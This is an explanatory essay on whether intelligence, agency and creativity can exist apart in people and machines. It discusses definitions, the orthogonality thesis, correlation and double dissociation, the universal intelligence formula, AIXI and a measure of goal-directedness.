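# Intelligence, agency and creativity: whether they can come apart, and what each combination would be

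## What do intelligence, agency and creativity mean here?

Roughly, intelligence is the ability to work things out, agency is the tendency to act towards goals, and creativity is the ability to make new things worth having. Most adults have some of each, so it is easy to mistake the three for a single trait. Machines often have much more of one than of another.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) point out that people do not usually call it an agent, because it only makes predictions. A "smart" robotic vacuum cleaner cannot predict protein structures, but it learns a map of the room by moving around, starts itself up from time to time to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is an agent, though a very limited one. The drawing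 program AARON can do neither of these jobs, but it can produce thousands of line drawings in a single style. The philosopher Margaret Boden reports in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that galleries including the Tate have exhibited the drawings, and that visitors who did not suspect that a program had made them remarked on them unprompted.

The comparison is crude because AlphaFold handles one kind of problem, and intelligence normally implies an ability to handle a range of them. Boden also leaves open whether a program like AARON is really creative or only appears to be. A more careful comparison requires defining intelligence, agency and creativity.

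### Intelligence

Intelligence here means how well a system predicts, infers and solves the problems it is given, across many kinds of problem. A system that never looks for problems of its own can still be highly intelligent.

This is close to one established use of the word. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called intelligence "the ability to solve hard problems". A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly.

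Many AI researchers define intelligence by success in reaching goals. John McCarthy called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence and summarized them by saying that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter (2007) turn that sentence into a formula in a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence*, where they also explain why they think it has to include a goal. They picture an agent that sends actions to its environment and receives observations and a reward signal, which indicates how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. They grant that something with no objective, or no desire to act on the world, might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no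 practical consequence.

That answer concerns measurement. It gives testers a reason to supply a goal, but it does not show that intelligence without one is impossible. The goal that the test needs is also rather minimal. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins settle, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to say "one" every time. If they seem biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter describe the player as an agent pursuing reward, but one could equally describe it as a device that forecasts coin tosses.

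In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to both approaches insofar as they measure skill at particular tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, he argues, so a person who plays it well must have learnt it, using abilities that would also help them learn much else. A chess program can play well without such abilities, because engineers can give a program almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar practice on tasks that neither could have known in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

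He also separates the learner from what it has learnt. In his scheme, a training algorithm that produces game-playing neural networks is the intelligent system. The finished network for one game is a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system could do at that point.

A system that knows a great deal but learns slowly does well on the problems put to it, so it rates highly under the working definition but poorly under Chollet's. Legg and Hutter raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child adapts quickly but makes mistakes that the adult knows how to avoid. The working definition favours the adult, though someone mainly interested in learning could reasonably choose a definition that favours the child.

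The two are closer on goals. Chollet assumes that his learner aims to produce skilful programs, and he says that he does not try to model why. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), concludes that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, but adds that the definition leaves unclear whether doing tasks on request is meant to be enough.

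### Agency and autonomy

Agency here means the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions towards goals over time, without a prompt at each step. Chai and Railton divide it into seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and autonomy. A sponge larva scores low on most of these. It has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. A motion-sensitive light switch also responds to its surroundings, but its response is fixed, and few people would credit it with much agency.

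People use the word "agency" in three senses that need separate treatment: pursuing a goal that someone else has set, choosing one's own goals, and acting without supervision.

A driverless taxi pursues a goal set by its passenger, but it plans the route, forms sub-goals along the way and makes split-second decisions to avoid accidents. On the working definition, it therefore has a fair amount of agency. Chai and Railton observe that human operators still specify most of the goals of AI systems, whereas natural agents, including humans, form and revise their end goals as well as their plans. If agency requires choosing one's own end goals, the taxi has none. The working definition does not require this, since the requirement would also exclude an employee who spends a year carrying out someone else's project.

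Autonomy is how far a system operates without human involvement, and a system can have high autonomy but low agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of software that can only call a calculator and runs continuously in the background of an application, doing many sums while nobody watches. An assistant that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback before continuing has more agency and less autonomy.

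Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator at the lowest level, then collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer at the highest. A developer can build an agent with the same model and tools to work at any of these levels.

Their account of agency relies rather heavily on tools. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and they rate the calculator program low because it has so few means of acting. But means seem closer to power than to agency. A prisoner in a cell has hardly any means and may still spend years planning an escape. On the working definition, the calculator program has little agency for a simpler reason: it has almost nothing to select. Either way, the case separates agency from autonomy. Chai and Railton, who count autonomy as one dimension of agency,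 could describe the same program as scoring unevenly across the dimensions, so the two papers differ here largely in how they classify autonomy.

### Creativity

Creativity here means how far a system produces things that are both new and valuable. This follows what psychologists call the standard definition, which in Runco and Jaeger's version requires originality and effectiveness. Novelty alone is not enough because there can be original nonsense, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces to Kant.

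The value condition is the disputed one. Critics point to ingenious methods of torture, which look creative but are certainly not good. The philosopher Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing needs only to be good of its kind, so a new method of torture can qualify by being good as torture. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate device that kills its victims immediately and so fails even as torture; they think it could still be creative. The working definition uses "valuable" in Gaut's sense and so excludes the failed device, which is a drawback, though probably a small one.

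Boden adds the condition that a creative product, whether a thought or a physical object, must be surprising as well as new and valuable. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is psychologically but not historically creative, and it would be perverse to call her unimaginative because Shakespeare had it first. The psychological sense is the relevant one for asking what a mind can do.

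Surprise matters to Margaret Boden because ideas can surprise us in different ways, each corresponding to a different process. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. The result surprises us the way a long-odds horse winning a race does.

Exploratory creativity takes place inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought with its own elements and rules, such as the limerick or a branch of chemistry. The thinker finds something that the rules already allowed. One of her examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Dickens's description of Scrooge as "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used seven. AARON also fits this category because it explores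 a single style of drawing without leaving it.

Transformational creativity changes the rules that determine which ideas are possible. Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom and arrived at a geometry that was impossible under the old rules. People who see such a step tend to wonder how anyone could have thought of it.

We can apply all of these terms by looking mainly at output rather than at how it was produced. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, call this the functionalist perspective and contrast it with an ontological one, which considers the process, the person and the social setting. They conclude that agents built from large language models are creative when judged by output, though not at the most sophisticated levels, but still lack key ingredients of creativity when judged by process and person. Runco himself has proposed adding authenticity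 and intentionality to the definition, which would make AI output "artificial creativity". The working definition includes neither and concerns only output.

### Definitions that answer the question in advance

The goal-achievement definition makes intelligence a property of agents, so "intelligent but not an agent" is a contradiction, and no experiment could produce an example. AlphaFold could be called an agent with the goal of predicting protein structures correctly, but then almost any problem-solver counts as an agent. Creativity raises the same problem. If creating means making something intentionally, only something with intentions can create, and creativity without agency is impossible by definition.

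Psychologists disagree about what intelligence includes, as the definitions collected by Legg and Hutter show. Cyril Burt wanted to measure a purely intellectual quality, so he tried to exclude the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. Alfred Binet thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, which he also called "initiative", among other names. Binet would therefore see a clever child's idleness as a deficiency in intelligence, whereas Burt would not.

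Howard Gardner counted the ability to create products that some culture values as a form of intelligence, so his definition includes much of creativity. George Stoddard's definition includes both creativity and agency. It requires a person to undertake activities that are difficult, adapted to a goal and marked by "the emergence of originals", and to sustain them under conditions that demand concentrated energy. By that definition, a person who lacks drive or originality is to that extent less intelligent, whatever problems they can solve.

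These definitions are better compared by how satisfactory they are than by which one is true. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) adopts a test from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposal for sharpening a vague everyday concept is never strictly right or wrong. Carnap judged such proposals by their similarity to existing usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chollet similarly says he is not trying to give the "one true" definition, only a useful one.

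Chen applies the test to six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. He settles on a modified version of the last, in which intelligence combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Benefiting from a prediction usually means acting on it, so the second part reintroduces a measure of agency. He also treats creativity as an aspect of intelligence that his framework explains. This approach may work well enough for ranking people and AI systems on a common scale, which is his aim, but it is poorly suited to finding out whether the three attributes can occur separately.

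The working definitions are not neutral either. They are deliberately narrow, and each includes as little as possible of the other two, so it is unsurprising that they differ. They still overlap in places. For example, a new proof of a hard theorem counts under both intelligence and creativity, because it solves a problem and is new and valuable. The definitions don't settle whether any actual person, animal or machine has a lot of one attribute and little of another.

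### Earlier proposals, and the matter of consciousness

No single text seems to have established the three-way distinction between intelligence, agency and creativity. Most of the relevant work discusses only two of the attributes at a time, and any case for separating all three has to draw on several literatures written without the others in mind.

The closest thing to a direct statement is *All the Following are Distinct* (Calcagni, 2024), a forum post by Gianluca Calcagni, an IT consultant with a degree in mathematics. It lists consciousness, emotionality, intelligence, personality, creativity and volition as properties that one could in theory activate independently in an artificial being. Calcagni uses "volition" as a synonym for agency, which a system has if it has preferences and a policy for choosing its next actions. He defines intelligence as the capacity to perform successfully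 on a new task, up to some chosen goal.

Calcagni defines creativity as intelligence measured on the goal of making artefacts, which makes it a part of intelligence. A system could still be good at forecasting and poor at making artefacts, so its intelligence and creativity scores can differ, but by definition a system with no intelligence cannot be creative. Several other items on his list are also defined in terms of one another. Emotionality, for instance, requires both consciousness and agency. He admits that the list is "very opinionated", and it is better evidence that people feel the need for such distinctions than that these six properties are independent.

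Another forum post, *The intelligence-sentience orthogonality thesis*, suggests that the attributes are easy to confuse because humans have all of them and live mostly among other humans, so they rarely have reason to tell the attributes apart. The post does not discuss creativity. Its author says in the comments that every agent needs some intelligence, but that some intelligent systems are not agents.

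The post is mainly about sentience, meaning that there is something it is like to be a given mind. The author argues that an AI player of the video game *StarCraft* has plenty of agency within the game, yet nobody infers from this that it feels anything. Some readers disputed how cleanly such notions separate, and the link between consciousness and the other attributes is a further question with its own large literature. The working definitions of intelligence, agency and creativity don't refer to experience, so they leave open whether a system with one or all of these attributes is conscious.

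## What would it take for the three to be independent?

The working definitions separate intelligence, agency and creativity. Whether they are independent in any further sense depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

Intelligence, agency and creativity are conceptually distinct if having one does not, by definition, entail having another. All eight combinations of high and low levels are possible if a system with each one could exist. The three are statistically independent in a given population if knowing a member's level of one doesn't help you predict its level of another. They are practically separable if someone can raise or lower one in a system while the others stay roughly where they were.

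| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual distinctness | A coherent description of something with one attribute and without the other | A derivation of one attribute from the definition of the other |
| Possibility of every combination | An actual example of each combination, or a sound design for one | An argument that some combination is contradictory or breaks a law of nature |
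| Statistical independence | A representative sample in which each level of one attribute is equally common at every level of the other | A reliable association between the two in that population |
| Practical separability | Changes to a system that move one attribute and leave the others alone | Repeated failure to do this, with an explanation of why it fails |

### Which claims follow from which

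If an actual system has one attribute and none of another, the first does not entail the second by definition. However, the absence of such an entailment does not show that a system with only the first could exist. The definition of a mouse does not rule out one the size of an elephant, but with a mouse's proportions its legs would break.

Statistical independence is a stronger claim than the claim that every combination is possible, provided the attributes vary. If half of a population is high in each attribute and the three are fully independent, each of the eight combinations occurs in about an eighth of the population. Practical separability also implies that every combination is possible, because someone who can change each attribute between low and high without changing the others can produce any combination.

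Statistical independence and practical separability do not imply each other. A stereo may have separate knobs for bass and treble, but if owners who turn one up are more likely to turn up the other, the two settings will be correlated. Conversely, suppose that making any system faster makes it less accurate, but better-built systems tend to be both faster and more accurate. These effects could cancel across the population, leaving speed and accuracy uncorrelated even though nobody could change one without changing the other.

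Checking the three attributes in pairs can miss an impossible combination. Suppose the only impossible combination were high intelligence and high creativity with low agency. Intelligent systems with low agency could still exist if they were uncreative, and creative systems with low agency could still exist if they were unintelligent. Every pairing of two attributes would therefore be possible, but only seven of the eight combinations of all three would be.

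### A model for the possibility claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means roughly skill at working out means to ends, and his main reason for the thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, a very intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

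The thesis is about which goals an agent has. It assumes there is an agent, so it cannot show that intelligence is possible without agency. It is useful here mainly as an example of how to state a possibility claim with its exceptions.

Bostrom lists three ways in which intelligence and goals might not be fully independent. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex goals. A system may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which also demands processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

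In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that holding them would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He also doesn't claim that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. His theoretical example is an idealised reward-seeker with unlimited computing power, which would work equally well whatever goal the reward was attached to. For agents that people could build, he thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely but do not prove it.

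The blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that exceptions like these defeat the thesis rather than qualify it, since limits on memory alone exclude countless goals. That seems right if the thesis covers every pairing of intelligence and goals. The objection matters less if the thesis is that we can infer little about an agent's goals from its high intelligence. The post accepts something close to this weaker claim, that goals could vary far more among possible minds than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

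The claim that all eight combinations of intelligence, agency and creativity are possible needs the same kinds of exceptions. Pursuing goals over time takes some ability to anticipate the effects of actions, so very high agency with no intelligence at all is probably impossible. Creativity also requires some intelligence when the valuable thing is the solution to a hard problem. For example, a system that cannot solve hard problems will produce a new proof only by luck. Bostrom's point about connection also applies, because a description of a goal stored in a computer's memory adds nothing to the computer's agency unless the process that selects actions uses it.

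Some combinations might exist but not last. Armstrong observes that greater intelligence would help with almost any goal, so an agent that can improve itself may not stay unintelligent. An agent whose goal is to stop acting would soon have no agency. These exceptions eliminate some extreme cases and make others unstable, but if "low" means a little rather than none, they do not obviously rule out any of the eight combinations.

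### Possible combinations and correlated attributes

Even if every combination of the attributes is possible, the attributes may still be related. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that showing a combination could exist has almost no bearing on how common it is. The post suggests that many readers of Bostrom have taken "every combination is possible" to mean "the attributes are unrelated", partly because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. The wording may have misled some of them, since 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility in a reworded poll.

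Take 100 systems and two attributes. Suppose 40 systems are high in both, 40 are low in both, 10 are high only in the first and 10 are high only in the second. Every combination exists. To get the correlation, multiply the two matching groups together, subtract the product of the two mixed groups, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals (the numbers high and low in each attribute). All four totals are 50, so the divisor is 50 × 50:

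(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

If the two attributes were statistically independent and the totals stayed the same, each group would contain 25 systems and the correlation would be 0. Here, a system that is high in the first attribute has an 80% chance of being high in the second, compared with 50% for all systems. If each mixed group had only one system and each matching group had 49, every combination would still exist, even though the correlation would be 0.96.

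So the 100 systems show that these two attributes are not statistically independent, but that it is possible for them to occur separately. Whether they are separable in practice remains open, because we can't learn from counting systems what would happen if someone altered one. Likewise, a high correlation between two attributes in people or AI models would not mean that they are the same attribute.

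The figure of 0.6 also depends on which systems are counted. Suppose researchers leave out the 40 that are low in both, perhaps because those systems don't seem worth studying. Of the remaining 60, 40 are high in both and 10 fall in each mixed group. Although the systems themselves haven't changed, the correlation is now (40 × 0 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 10), or −0.2.

### Pooling insects and people

Adding the wrong cases can be as misleading as leaving cases out. Suppose a researcher scores equal numbers of insects and people on intelligence and agency. In this invented example, each insect gets 1 or 2 on each attribute, each person gets 9 or 10, and all four possible pairs of scores are equally common within each group. The more intelligent members of each group are therefore no more agentic than the others, and the correlation within each group is exactly zero.

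In the pooled sample, the correlation between intelligence and agency is about 0.98. Nearly all the variation comes from the eight-point gap between the average insect and the average person, which is the same for both attributes. The figure is correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that more intelligent people tend to be more agentic, or that raising an insect's intelligence would raise its agency. Mixing people with rocks, which have neither attribute, would produce a similar correlation.

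Pooling can also reverse a relationship, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when a larger share of people with recorded cases died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China. This can happen if more of Italy's cases were in older people. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) warns biologists that a correlation between two variables may change direction once they take species into account.

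Pooling is sometimes appropriate. Someone who wants to know whether intelligence and agency go together across the animal kingdom, for example, has to include insects. But for minds in general, there is no natural way to decide how many insects, people and programs to put in the sample, and the answer depends heavily on that mix. We therefore can't say whether intelligence and agency are statistically independent until someone names a population.

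### Double dissociation

Psychologists who study brain injury look for double dissociations, which are pairs of patients where one does well on a first task and badly on a second, and the other does the reverse. Davies illustrates the method in *Double Dissociation* with two patients known as HM and KF.

In the 1960s the dominant model of memory held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. HM, after surgery on both temporal lobes, could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat six digits. The model could explain this, because the surgery might have removed something that long-term memory needs and short-term memory does not. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learnt new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he called this "theoretically impossible". The case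 shifted support towards models with another route into long-term memory.

A single dissociation is weak evidence of separate systems because one task may be harder than the other. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones doesn't necessarily have a separate system for each, since rare words are harder to read. Finding another patient with the opposite pattern only partly solves this problem.

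*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) shows how a double dissociation can arise without separate abilities. If two tasks draw on a single mental resource, performance on the first might fall in proportion to the resource lost, while performance on the second barely changes until about 30% is gone and then drops steeply. A patient who has lost 25% would then do better on the second task, and a patient who has lost 70% would do better on the first. Together they would look like a double dissociation, though they differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

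Davies's remedy, taken from Shallice, is to compare the patients with each other on each task. In the example from Bates and colleagues, the less damaged patient does better on both tasks. In a true cross-over, each patient does better than the other on one task, as HM and KF do. A single resource cannot produce a cross-over if having more of it never makes performance worse, because the patient with more would do at least as well on both tasks. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove a related result that if a change in conditions raises one measure and lowers another, the two measures cannot both rise with a single process.

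Comparing systems with each other also avoids the need for a common scale for intelligence and agency, which doesn't exist. It is unclear what it would mean for a robotic vacuum cleaner to be more agentic than it is intelligent. It is much clearer that the vacuum cleaner is more of an agent than AlphaFold and that AlphaFold solves harder problems, so the pair forms a rough cross-over.

A cross-over can occur even when two abilities are strongly correlated. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres involved in language. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. One patient named 95% of the pictures but repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word. A separate route for naming might explain the first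 patient, but not the correlation. Unreliable tests can also produce opposite cases by chance, so Bates and colleagues want researchers to calculate how unusual a pair of scores is, given the correlation.

Even a genuine cross-over does not prove that two abilities have separate machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. They form a perfect double dissociation, but the same digestive system handles both foods, apart from some small chemical differences. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites earlier work in which networks with no clearly separable components also produced double dissociations. Davies replies that a double dissociation is meant to support whichever theory best explains it, not to prove that theory, and that other evidence can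 change which explanation is best.

This objection matters less for the question about combinations. An intelligent system with little agency and an agentic system with little intelligence would show that both mixed combinations exist, even if intelligence and agency relied on most of the same mechanisms. Similarly, some people can eat prawns but not peanuts, or the reverse, whatever the two foods have in common.

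Practical separability requires a different test. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg counts two processes as separate modules if each can change independently of the other. His test is to find one factor that changes only the first process and another that changes only the second, which he distinguishes from a double dissociation of tasks. For intelligence and agency, for example, that would mean one alteration that made a system more agentic without making it noticeably better or worse at solving problems, and another that made it better at solving problems without making it noticeably more or less agentic.

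### The cost of keeping things separate

The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* argues roughly that intelligence and goals can be separated, but that keeping them separate is too inefficient to matter. In a fully separated design, one component predicts the consequences of actions, a second scores those consequences against a goal, and a planner uses both to choose. An engineer could replace the goal and leave the rest alone. But planning every step from scratch takes a great deal of computation, so many learning systems instead train a network to go straight from situations to actions. What the network learns for one goal may be useless for another. Some systems go further and learn only the facts about the world that are relevant to their reward.

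Full separation is therefore one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency. According to the post, both humans and powerful deep-learning systems fall somewhere in between. If the same holds for intelligence, agency and creativity, efficient systems will reuse parts across them, and changing one attribute will often disturb the others.

Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and that something can be very difficult and still be possible. They are right about the thesis, but their reply does not defend separability in practice. Another defence is to deny the extra difficulty. The online reference work Arbital, on its *Orthogonality Thesis* page, gives a stronger version of the thesis: "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." On this view, an agent should be no harder to make than its goal is to achieve. This claim is about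 how hard it is to design an agent for a given goal, whereas the objection is mostly about a finished system that can switch between goals, so they could both be true.

The distinction between designing and switching also matters for the eight combinations. Flexibility within a single system takes a lot of resources, but a developer who wants good predictions and no agency doesn't need that flexibility, because they can leave agency out. According to the post, specialising in one or a few things takes relatively few resources. If so, pressure for efficiency could make attributes hard to adjust separately within any one system while also producing many specialised systems that are high in one attribute and low in another.

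## Can each be given its own formula?

Writing a definition as a formula leaves less room for vagueness. If intelligence, agency and creativity each had a formula that measured it without drawing on the other two, that would be good evidence that the three are conceptually distinct. Researchers have proposed formulas for all three, but none of the best-known ones isolates its attribute completely.

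### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into this formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward |
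| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | A sum over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
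| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The formula adds up the reward the agent can expect in every possible environment, giving more weight to simpler ones.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 3 and 10 bits long (real ones would be longer). Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the reward in the first adds 0.0625 to its score, while a perfect performance in the second adds only about 0.001. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter expect that a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

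They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four terms and then 58. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will do well on average if simple environments are given more weight.

The weights have attracted criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that K depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, so a different language could change how some agents rank. No program can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says this makes the formula difficult to turn into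 a practical test.

Whether the formula separates intelligence from agency depends on V, not on these objections. V is an amount of reward, which an agent earns by acting. A machine that perfectly predicts everything it sees but never does anything has no rule for choosing actions, so there is no π to put into the formula and the machine has no score. If we counted its silence as an action repeated for ever, it would score something, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but a stone would get the same score.

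A tester could instead count the machine's predictions as actions and reward correct ones, as in Legg and Hutter's coin-guessing game. The machine would then do well on forecasting tasks. But the tester would have supplied both the goal and the means of pursuing it, and the machine would still do badly on tasks that depend on choosing between actions.

Machines that only watch can also be tested formally. In the C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, the subject completes sequences whose complexity the tester has calculated. An easy item is "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, and a harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g. Their main objection is that the test is passive, since success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". That is a good reason to add a second test that involves acting, but not to deny that the spectator is intelligent. The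 C-Test is closer than Υ to the working definition of intelligence.

### Splitting AIXI into a predictor and a planner

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Υ. No computer could run it, but it has an exact, two-part definition.

The first part is a predictor that uses Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computable hypothesis about the environment and gives each one a starting probability that halves with every additional bit of complexity. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of hypotheses that made the observation likely and lower the probability of the rest. It forecasts by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. According to the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other method makes fewer prediction errors on average across computable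 environments.

The second part is a planner. It considers every available course of action, uses the predictor to estimate the total reward from each, and takes the first step of the best one. Unlike the predictor, the planner needs a setting for how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

A small game from Legg and Hutter's paper shows that the two parts can vary separately. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. In round k, resting there gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding down gives 2^(−k). An agent that climbs in one round slides down in the next. Over the first two rounds, resting twice gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding gives 1/4. Suppose two agents have the same flawless predictor, but one looks a single round ahead and the other looks two. The first always rests and the second climbs. The second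 gets more reward and a higher Υ, so Υ can change when only the planning has changed.

At least in this model, removing the planner leaves a complete and coherent predictor, so the definition of prediction does not entail agency. Without the predictor, however, the planner cannot compare plans. It could work with a much worse predictor, but it needs some forecast of what its actions will do.

Attaching a planner also changes what the predictor has to do. If you see a neighbour leave home with an umbrella, you can infer that she may have seen a forecast of rain, but you learn nothing about the weather by picking one up yourself on a whim. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) works out the rule that a system that acts should update on its observations as usual but not treat its own past actions as evidence. A predictor designed for a system that only observes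 would therefore make mistakes if an engineer connected it to a planner without marking which events were the system's own actions.

Both parts are incomputable, so the split does not show that anyone could build either one. Nor does it show that real systems contain a boundary between them. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that the predictor could in principle handle most of what is difficult in AIXI. This is plausible because a system that can forecast what a competent agent would do next could act competently by carrying out its forecasts, with little separate planning. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far AI models fine-tuned with rewards learn to make decisions in this implicit way.

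### Measuring goal-directedness

Agency has no single standard formula, but goal-directedness, which is a large part of it, has several. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much attributing goals helps with that prediction.

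Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. They use four steps to calculate to what extent the mouse is pursuing the cheese.

1. State the possible goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and how well it does. For this mouse, the result is a formula for the probability of moving towards the cheese, e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), in which β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it nearly always goes the right way.
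3. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is ln 2, about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.
4. Compare the accuracy of that prediction with a blind guess. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 under the goal, and ln 0.5 = −0.69 under a blind guess. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes left also scores 0 because, although its behaviour is perfectly regular, the cheese's location does not help us predict it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, since its behaviour depends on the cheese just as reliably as that of the mouse that finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could be added to treat avoidance differently.

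The formula has no term for problem-solving ability, but ability still affects the score. Suppose one mouse badly wants the cheese but has poor eyesight and goes the wrong way a fifth of the time. Another sees perfectly but is half-hearted and wanders off equally often. Both score 0.19. If a tester knew what the first mouse could see and calculated its score from that, the score would rise to 0.69, because the mouse always does the best it can with its information. Separating motivation from competence here therefore requires knowing what the mouse perceives as well as how it behaves.

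In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area on a small grid from one square to as many as four and measured how goal-directed optimal agents were with respect to the target. Goal-directedness fell as the target became easier to reach. This makes sense if MEG measures how strongly behaviour suggests that success was no accident, but it also means that an agent fully committed to its goal can score low because the goal is easy to achieve.

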